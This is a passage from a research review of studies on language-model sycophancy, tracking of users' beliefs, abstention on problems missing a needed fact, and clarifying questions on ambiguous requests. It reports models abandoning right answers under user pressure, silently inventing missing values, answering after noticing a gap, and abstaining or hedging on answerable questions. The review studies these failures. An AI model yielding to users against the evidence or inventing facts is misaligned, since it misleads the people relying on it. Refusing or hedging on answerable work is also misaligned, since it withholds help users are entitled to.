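Averaged over the seven models, switching was 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more common, depending on the subject, when the answers had varied. Some of what other tests count as sycophancy is therefore probably ordinary uncertainty.

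Guo and colleagues call the remaining switches, by models that had always given the same answer, "pure sycophancy", which seems too strong. In the main experiment, the user's message only asked the model to consider an alternative option, without endorsing it. The researchers also appear to have measured entropy over the four original options, and a model can be sure that B beats A, C and D but still prefer a new option, E, when it sees it. A model that gives the same answer 100 times can also be wrong. Gemma 3 27B was this consistent on around 90% of the questions, but in Kumaran's tests it got fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions right.

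A follow-up experiment compared the neutral message with one that said "I believe the correct answer is" and one that attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often when the source had more authority. For GPT-5.4 on economics questions, authority mattered mainly when the model was uncertain, which is close to what Bayes' rule recommends. Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switched more often for sources with more authority even when their earlier answers had been consistent. Models also switched more often to options they had found plausible in earlier sampling. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiment didn't measure how often switching would help when a suggestion might be right.

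### Disagreement with and without an alternative

A user who says "I think that's wrong" gives the model less information than one who names another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, got 59.5% right, and then received one of several follow-up messages.

| User's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
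|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

When the user disagreed and said nothing more, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. If a user disagrees without giving a reason or an alternative, a model with a good first answer and no good second one should usually keep the first, perhaps with less confidence, and ask what the user has in mind.

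Naming an answer had a much more specific effect, which didn't get stronger when the user also told the model it was wrong. The model lost 77 right answers when the user only stated a wrong answer, and 30 when the user added the accusation. Stating the right answer corrected about as many errors with the accusation (65) as without it (57).

Hedging the suggestion made no visible difference either. The model corrected 29.5% of the responses when the user said "I think it's" followed by the right answer, and 28.5% when the user gave only the answer. It corrected 4.5% when the user said "I think you might be off". Tran also supplied the right answer in 81 cases where the model had kept its wrong answer when asked again. The model accepted 79% of these corrections when the user hedged and 78% when the user didn't.

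This seems to conflict with the weak effect of "I am not very sure" in the tests by Seo and colleagues. One likely reason is that people often say "I think" out of politeness, so it indicates less doubt than "I am not very sure". The hedged suggestions in these figures were also all correct, and a model can sometimes recognise a right answer that it failed to recall. It would then have a reason to accept the answer however the user phrased it.

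The other models were also small, mostly between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They always corrected far more errors when the user named the right answer than when the user asked again, but they differed in how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. On the same kind of trivia questions, Phi-4 accepted 50 corrections and gave up only 8 right answers when the user contradicted it and named a wrong alternative. Llama 3 8B accepted 48 corrections and gave up 56 right answers.

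Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. When the user rejected its answer and supplied the right one, accuracy rose to 84.5% while average stated confidence fell by 0.15. Confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user agreed with its answer. Other models didn't show this pattern, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose.

### When yielding is reasonable

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy should be judged by the support available when the model changed its answer, not by whether the new answer is wrong. If a source has been right on 90% of earlier questions, following it can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong this time. A model that adopts an unsupported guess is only lucky if the guess is right. On this view, yielding is sycophantic when the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves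 as evidence, and this can only be seen over many cases.

The researchers tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when its source was said to have been more accurate in the past. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

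The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This probably isn't an attempt to please the user, because the user's claim had much the same effect when the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers.

A further comparison included questions that the models had first got wrong, with the user or source now suggesting the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a reliable source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Opus 5 would score far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources, and half of the suggestions were correct. Its two rates differ by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so there is little sign that Opus 5 was better at telling good evidence from bad,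 and it was mostly just less willing to change its answers. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow reliable sources.

*BASIL* (2025) addresses this problem by separately measuring how far a model's stated probability moves after it learns of a user's belief and whether the new probability is closer to the Bayesian answer than the old one was. A large movement can then count in a model's favour if the belief was informative. *BASIL* also attributes the same belief to a third party to control for the extra influence of the user.

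Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure the opposite ideal, a model whose expressed belief doesn't depend on the user's at all. They wrote over 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and had other language models estimate the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. For every claim they fitted a line

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

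where v is the user's apparent belief, c is the belief expressed in the reply, and the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The score is the average slope β times 100. If a model with a score of 28 starts at 50% and the user's belief goes from 50% to 90%, the model's goes to about 65%.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
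| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

In the instruction prompts, the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign or a report. All 18 models scored higher on these prompts, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks for which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. Users therefore seem to influence models more when they treat an opinion as an assumption than when they ask about it.

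Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that contained new evidence and chose claims on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know more than the model, so zero is a reasonable target. It would be the wrong target if the user were a pharmacist giving an opinion about a drug interaction that the model barely knows. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

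### Hesitant users who get more agreement

On factual questions, the models tested by Seo and colleagues followed hesitant users less. When a question has no correct answer, models can follow hesitant users more. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. On average, the models said yes 41% of the time to "Willow is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time to "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the hesitant version.

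Part of the gap may come from what "maybe" means, since a model can agree that each of two names might be better without contradicting itself. Parikh therefore also tried "I should go with Willow, maybe?", which doesn't require a comparison. The gap shrank to 20.6 points, so hesitation still had a substantial effect.

Models don't always agree less with users who sound sure. "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" expresses at least as much commitment as "right?", but it raised agreement by 24 points compared with a neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less than at baseline after "right?" and 48 points more when the user had settled on the name. The models apparently reacted more to the form of the request than to how sure the user was. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports a related pattern in which claims phrased as questions drew the least sycophancy, and three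 Claude models moved away from the user's view when the question expressed strong commitment. Parikh's results don't show which response was better, because the personal decisions had no right answers, but they show that a model's reaction to "maybe" in one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. A later section covers opinions about moral disputes, which raise further problems.

### Whether models keep track of what the user believes

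To weigh a user's opinion, a model first has to recognise that the user holds it, whether or not it is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. They collected 500 true statements and wrote a false version of each. One of the 13 tasks has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is one of the true or false statements and the correct answer is always yes.

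The 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, averaged 92.1% accuracy when the statement was true and 54.4% when it was false. GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and GPT-4 from 93.4% to 22.0%. When the belief belonged to "James" or "Mary" instead of the user, accuracy on false statements was about 81%. Excluding one model, it rose to about 92% when the prompt added that a second person didn't share the belief. The extra sentence makes it clearer that the question is about people's beliefs, so the models may have been able to do the task but misread the question.

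Other KaBLE tasks asked whether the statement itself was true. Models accepted 85.7% of true statements with no introduction, 92.1% after "I know that" and 83.7% after "I believe that". They evidently treated "I know", but not "I believe", as a reason to agree. It isn't clear whether "I know" improved their judgment. A model that said yes more often would also have accepted more true statements, and the tasks can't rule this out because Suzgun and colleagues set no correct answer for false statements after "I know that".

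Nguyen and Salim tested 18 expressions, all variations on this belief question, on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The user's confidence does not seem to have determined the results. Accuracy was higher on true statements than on false ones by nearly the same amount for "I vaguely remember" (50 points) and "I am certain" (49 points), and by less for "I believe" (28 points). For "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower on true statements.

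The percentages had no gradual effect either. The five largest models' accuracy stayed above 73%, and usually above 90%, at every level from "0% confident" to "80% confident". Accuracy on false statements fell sharply only at "100% confident", as described earlier, while accuracy on true statements changed by less than 5 points at that level. Perhaps models check the facts when a user claims complete certainty but not when the user is "80% confident". The high scores at lower levels are weak evidence that models understand the numbers, because the question repeats the user's wording and a model can say yes by matching it. Asking "Do I think this is more likely true than false?" after "I am 20% confident" would test whether the model understood the number.

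Nguyen and Salim had another model classify a sample of the written reasoning. In 43% of the responses, the reasoning mainly checked whether the statement was true. Those responses were right 25% of the time on false statements, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models on false statements.

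| Expression | No instruction | Check required | Check permitted | Check forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding the check improved accuracy for every group of expressions, so confusion about the task caused much of the failure. Even making the check optional helped, probably because that instruction also mentioned the user's stated belief. Forbidding the check also raised accuracy on true statements, from 86.2% to 94.5% for the first group.

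Model size and age alone did not explain the failure. With "I believe" and no extra instruction, Gemma 3 27B got 97% of the false statements right, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B got 33%. Forbidding the check raised the Qwen model's score to 96%.

In the "we think" experiment, models repeated a stated opinion when the researchers wanted them to check it. Here they made the opposite error, checking an opinion that the researchers wanted them to repeat. Banning fact-checking altogether would be a poor remedy in a real conversation, since a user with a false belief usually needs to hear that it is false. A reply such as "Yes, you said you believe that, but it isn't true" would both acknowledge the belief and correct it, though the multiple-choice format scores only the "yes".

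## Questions with a necessary fact removed

When a prompt omits a fact that the answer depends on, longer reasoning can't supply it. Researchers mostly study such prompts with mathematics problems, because they can delete one quantity and check that the remaining facts no longer determine the answer.

### A contest score without the scoring rule

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ten-question contest. A student gains 5 points for each right answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29. If she got c answers right, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c is 7.

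In the altered version, right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, but the prompt doesn't say how many. If a right answer earns a points and a wrong one costs b, then

c = (29 + 10b) / (a + b).

Even if a and b are whole numbers, Olivia could have got one, three, seven or nine answers right. For example, she got three right if a is 12 and b is 1, and nine if a is 4 and b is 7.

Tong and colleagues sort responses to such problems into five kinds and give each a score. The replies below are invented illustrations.

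| Kind of response | Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invents the value silently | "Olivia got 7 right." | 0 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one, 7." | 25 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information." | 50 |
| Answers conditionally | "(29 + 10b) / (a + b), where a and b are the points gained and lost." | 75 |
| Asks | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 100 |

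The ranking is debatable. A user who can't reply gets more from the formula than from a clarifying question, and a stated assumption is easy to correct. But few would dispute that silently inventing the missing fact is worst, because the user can't tell that anything is wrong.

GPT-5 averaged 20 on 274 problems of this sort, in results published in August 2026. The other models, which included DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and several versions of Qwen, averaged between 4 and 12. A model that abstained every time would have scored 50. Different mixes of responses can produce the same average, so a score of 20 could come from asking one time in five and inventing values otherwise, or from mostly stating assumptions. The published breakdown by type of alteration doesn't resolve this, because GPT-5's overall score is higher than its score on any of the six types. That is impossible for an average,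 so the breakdown must use a different scale or contain an error.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a stricter design. It treats a problem as a set of variables linked by constraints and removes the value of exactly one necessary variable, so that asking the user one question would make the problem solvable. The altered contest problem wouldn't qualify, because both a and b are missing. With this design, researchers can check whether a model can identify the missing fact, as well as whether it declines to answer.

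### Better at solving, worse at abstaining

The broadest test is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and includes answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: they have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask about events too recent for the model's training data, are subjective, lack a needed detail in their context, or don't make clear what the user wants.

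The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The contest problem would then read only "How many correct answers did she have?" This omission is much easier to notice than a missing number in an otherwise complete story.

Among the ten models in the main comparison, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B were the best at abstaining on average. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained almost equally well. Results varied far more between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions.

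Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. They paired DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems but abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They also abstained less on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised.

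The test cut off reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, but this is probably not the main cause of the result. When the researchers varied the limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, more reasoning raised accuracy but left abstention the same or worse.

Tong and colleagues measured both effects in numbers. They trained models with reinforcement learning on complete problems only, rewarding correct final answers.

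| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy, before and after | Score on incomplete problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% → 65% | 23 → 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% → 69% | 29 → 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% → 3% | 3 → 6 |

The two Qwen models got much better at solving problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and much worse at handling incomplete problems. Llama did neither, so the trade-off isn't universal. The researchers had just fine-tuned the Qwen models on their own synthetic data, so part of the decline may come from losing recently learned habits.

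The training seems to have mostly changed the model's default behavior without removing its ability to abstain. When instructed to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, Qwen3-8B scored 73% on a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 74% after. Without that instruction, its score on the same set, measured on the five-part scale, fell from 34 to 9.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1, that its developers released after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. But for questions with a missing detail, abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from examples of good responses. The researchers suggest that those examples included too few incomplete questions.

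### Thousands of words about a missing number

In April 2025, Fan, Li and colleagues showed in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* what reasoning models write when a problem has no solution. They removed one number from each of 582 school word problems, checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable, and compared the models' responses to the original and altered versions. The first three models in the table don't produce long reasoning.

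| Model | Tokens, complete | Tokens, number removed | Abstained, number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

Every reasoning model wrote at least twice as much when a number was missing. Much of the extra text consisted of repeated rereadings of the question and guesses about what the user had meant. Most of these models also abstained less often than the non-reasoning models. The exception is o1, which had the highest abstention rate in the table even though its responses more than doubled in length.

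All the models in the table abstained on fewer than 2% of the complete problems, so general caution can't explain much of their abstention on the incomplete ones. But the test had no version that removed an irrelevant number, so it can't show whether the models recognised that the missing number mattered.

Models abstained much more often when the gap was easy to see. Fan and colleagues also paired stories with questions from other problems, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by "How many pencils does she have?" The ordinary models abstained on 92–99% of these, DeepSeek-R1 on 84% and s1.1 on 57%. GPT-4o abstained on only 15% and o1 on 31% of competition problems with a condition removed, where seeing the gap takes some mathematics.

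DeepSeek-R1 also failed on some of the simplest cases. It abstained on 6% of questions such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 78% for o1. When it was asked for the value of a with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can give an unsupported answer because it fails to detect the missing fact, or because it detects the gap and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (May 2026) distinguished these cases in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning identified missing information, then checked whether the tested model abstained in its final answer. The questions came from Fan and colleagues' set and four parts of AbstentionBench.

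| Response to incomplete questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap and answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Both models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had detected a missing fact, but these make up only a third of DeepSeek's unsupported answers and two-fifths of Qwen's. If both models had abstained whenever they detected a missing fact, they would still have abstained on only about half of the questions.

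*AbstentionOPSD* gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The prompt omits the per-minute rate for the first 16 minutes. The last 20 minutes cost $4, so the total is $4 plus 16 times the missing rate. A reasoning model will often note within a few sentences that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. Qwen3-4B still answered more than 40% of the time when it had explicitly identified a missing premise.

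When a model's reasoning mentions that a fact is missing, it usually does so early. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to reach that point. They also gave some of the questions to people and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants took about as long on incomplete questions as on complete ones, and abstained more accurately than any of the reasoning models.

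A reasoning model may write that information is missing without firmly concluding that it is. Reasoning models raise many doubts and dismiss most of them, often correctly. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, more of the apparent abstentions were on answerable questions. This was particularly true for s1.1, which is designed to encourage writing "wait" and self-criticism.

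Models can also find errors in a prompt that they would otherwise miss or leave unmentioned if they are told to check for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested prompts with faulty premises, such as a problem in which 10% of a library's books are in German and, a sentence later, 20% are. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out 4.0% of the errors without the instruction to check and 74.2% with it. GPT-4.1 went from 28.2% to 73.2%. The researchers gave the instruction only with faulty problems, so some of the increase could come from models becoming more likely to report errors in any problem, including sound ones. The results still suggest that many failures come from not checking, or not reporting the result, rather than from being unable to detect the error.

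### Answering a different question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (April 2026) propose that a model that should have abstained has often given a reasonable answer to a question the user didn't ask. For example, a model that answers 7 to the altered contest problem has answered a version in which right answers earn 5 points and wrong answers lose 2.

The proposed remedy, Trace Inversion, needs no training. The model first writes out its reasoning, then reconstructs the question from that reasoning alone. Three tests compare the reconstruction with the original: one computes a similarity score, one uses a language model to judge whether the two have the same intent and context, and one uses a separate safety model to check whether the original supports the reconstruction. If at least two tests find a mismatch, the system abstains. In the contest example,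 the reconstructed question would probably include the invented points, which the original doesn't contain.

The researchers tested four models on nine datasets and counted a decision as correct if the system withheld a wrong answer or gave a right one.

| Model | Best of five earlier methods | Trace Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.4% | 73.3% |
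| gpt-oss-120b | 64.8% | 76.2% |

Trace Inversion made the correct decision 78% of the time on average on word problems that included unanswerable ones, and 83% of the time on ordinary school mathematics, where every question had an answer. On the school mathematics, a system that never abstained would score as high as the model's own accuracy, which could be above 83%, since even Qwen3-8B solved 94% of similar problems after Tong and colleagues trained it. Trace Inversion may therefore have withheld many right answers on easy questions, but the combined score doesn't separate those from wrong answers that it let through.

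The idea that the model answers a different question is also an incomplete explanation. A model that invents a missing value has changed the question almost by definition, but this doesn't explain why it invented the value. The idea fits best when the model never detected the gap. A model that writes "the opening rate isn't given" has interpreted the question correctly, at least for a moment, so something else must lead it to continue. Given the experiments with Tülu and Qwen, training that rewards final answers is the more likely reason in such cases.

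### What the remedies cost on complete questions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often, with little loss of precision, when the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) described when not to answer. Other researchers have tried to train models to abstain.

Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. The model must list what the prompt provides, check whether anything needed is missing, and write a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. Training rewarded correct abstentions and penalized abstentions on complete questions. They compared the method with a prompt and with plain reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions.

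*AbstentionOPSD* describes a training method that uses one incomplete question, the payphone problem. A frozen copy of the model receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The model in training doesn't receive the instruction, but learns to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities. After ten updates, it behaves much as though the instruction were always in its prompt.

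| Model and remedy | Abstained on incomplete questions | Right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| with a prompt | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| with a prompt | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| with plain reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 96.1% |
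| with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| with a prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| trained on 1,120 mixed examples | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The Qwen3-4B results come from a different test, so they aren't comparable with the other rows.

Every remedy lost some right answers, so whether one is worth using depends on how often users leave out a necessary fact. Suppose a remedy adds g percentage points of correct abstentions on incomplete questions and loses l points of right answers on complete ones. If all errors are equally bad, the remedy helps overall when the share of incomplete questions exceeds l / (g + l).

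For Judge-Then-Solve on the DeepSeek model, g is 69.9 and l is 5.0, so the threshold is about 7%, the same as for the larger Qwen model. For the prompt on Qwen3-4B, it is only 1%. Training on the payphone problem beats that prompt only if more than 22% of questions are incomplete. The tests contained far more incomplete questions than that, so any overall score favours the more cautious model.

With Judge-Then-Solve, the DeepSeek model declined to answer 7.6% of the complete questions, but its share of right answers fell by only 5.0 points. Some of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong.

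Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases in which a model identified a gap but answered anyway, partly because its format requires the model to state a verdict and then act on it. It did less to help models identify gaps. The larger Qwen model identified 72.9% of them with Judge-Then-Solve and 72.8% with the prompt. Nearly all the unsupported answers it still gave with Judge-Then-Solve were to questions whose gaps it had missed.

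Tong and colleagues gave higher rewards for asking for the missing information and for conditional answers than for plain abstention. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 52 on their incomplete problems, compared with 9 after training on complete problems alone. Always abstaining would score 50, so that result means little by itself. But the model still solved 91.5% of complete school problems, compared with 93.9% after training on complete problems alone, and did about equally well on AIME. A version that learned only to say "I don't know" scored 49 on the incomplete problems and solved 88.0% of the school problems. Rewarding more useful responses therefore seems to have reduced accuracy on complete problems less than rewarding abstention alone.

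In a shorter training run, raising the proportion of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the score on incomplete problems from 28 to 53 but reduced accuracy on complete school problems from 92% to 82%.

### Does shorter reasoning help?

Tsvilodub and colleagues reasoned that models should stop once they have found the gap. In September 2026 they reported training four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with the reward

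r = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92.

A model could also raise its reward by pointing out later in its response that a fact was missing, which would defeat the purpose. The researchers checked, and the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

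They compared this reward with two simpler ones. The token counts are averages for incomplete questions, and the last column gives the change in accuracy on complete questions.

| Reward | Tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | – |
| Correct response only | 1,170 | −0.02 |
| Correct response, with a penalty for length | 243 | −0.09 |
| Correct response, with a penalty for reasoning after the gap | 591 | −0.03 |

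Abstention improved with all three rewards. The paper's summary gives the new reward's average gain as 14.7%, while its results section gives 0.175. Models rewarded only for correct responses also improved, and they wrote almost as much as before, so better abstention doesn't require shorter reasoning. Training on questions that call for abstention, which made up about 60% of the training set, probably accounts for much of the improvement. The new reward's clearer advantage is that it roughly halved the length of the reasoning without the loss of accuracy that came with a general length penalty.

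The prompt in this test also included a warning that information might be missing, so the results don't show how well these models would abstain without it.

### Legal questions that omit decisive facts

A proof can show that a fact is necessary to solve a mathematics problem, but in law an expert has to judge which omissions matter. A tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit might not mention the state they live in or whether they signed a lease, and either could change the answer.

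*InsufficiencyBench*, published in August 2026, has 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions that lack a material fact. Practising attorneys annotated the questions, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises the omission, identifies what is missing and avoids a premature conclusion.

None of the ten frontier models did this well. The median model identified 44% of the missing elements. The best F2 score was 0.46, where

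F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

R is the share of missing elements that the model names, and P is the share of the elements it names that really are missing. F2 gives more weight to R, on the view that overlooking a decisive fact is worse than asking about an unimportant one. A model could score about 0.46 with P = 0.55 and R = 0.44, or 0.45 by listing nearly everything a lawyer might want to know, with P = 0.15 and R = 0.9.

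The complete questions help show whether a model hedges because a fact is missing or hedges regardless. Some models hedged on every question, while others assumed the missing facts without saying so. No model qualified its answers to the incomplete questions while answering the complete ones directly.

*LexPilot* (2026) reports a similar problem in Chinese civil cases. Three models received advice requests that lacked essential details. They pointed out the omission in only 4.2–7.3% of cases and predicted a verdict in 34.4–41.3%. In another 19.7–32.0%, they gave general advice without saying how the missing details might affect it. Such advice may contain no false statements, but it doesn't tell the user which details to find out.

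### Caution in newer models

Most of the detailed results above come from small models or from models released in 2024 and 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tests eight newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the correct option replaced by a wrong one. It shows why a higher abstention rate wouldn't by itself mean the problem is solved. The questions keep all their facts, so this is only indirect evidence about missing information.

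When the correct option was present, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36–49%, and OpenAI's Astra on 63%. Removing the correct option raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

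Abstaining when the correct option was present may sometimes have been sensible, since a model can't always identify that option. But the differences between models were far larger than the effect of removing the correct option.

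## Ambiguous requests and whether models ask before acting

A user who makes an ambiguous request usually knows what they meant, so one question from the model can resolve the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie found that models seldom ask. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 14B.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

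The tests used 1,000 trivia questions from a collection called AmbigQA. Of these, 425 had one reading and 575 had several. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The collection also contains 2,460 rewritten questions, each spelling out one reading of an ambiguous question.

Su and Cardie first had the models answer the questions normally. Separately, they asked the models only to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They had another model, GPT-5 nano, classify the normal responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models.

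| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Every model except GPT-4 recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but the models almost always answered directly, and none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of these questions.

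Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B did so almost as often as it did for the ambiguous ones, so its judgments are weak evidence that it knew which questions were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more often than on the ambiguous ones. The classification also counts a response that names the actress in each film as a plain answer, although that response makes the ambiguity obvious. The figures therefore show that models rarely ask for clarification, but not how often they answer without revealing the ambiguity.

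Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models' answers became more accurate, but their clarifying questions became even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 0.3%, and four models asked no clarifying questions. They suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. For example, a passage about the 2014 film answers "Who played Annie?" without indicating that the user might have meant another version.

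Su and Cardie base this explanation on the judgment setting, where the passages made most models more likely to call a question unambiguous. Their published figures are more mixed when averaged over the ten models.

| Questions | Called ambiguous without passages | Called ambiguous with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Clear from the start | 49.4% | 38.5% |
| Rewritten to have one reading | 46.8% | 51.8% |

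With passages, the models got better at telling ambiguous questions from those that were clear from the start, and the difference grew from 12.5 to 20.6 points. But they got worse at telling ambiguous questions from rewrites of the same questions, where the difference shrank from 15.1 to 7.3 points. A likely reason is that a question about the 2014 *Annie* can still bring up passages about the other films. If so, the models were responding more to how varied the passages were than to the question's wording. The rewrites are closer to paired prompts, so they better test whether a model understands which reading the user has specified.

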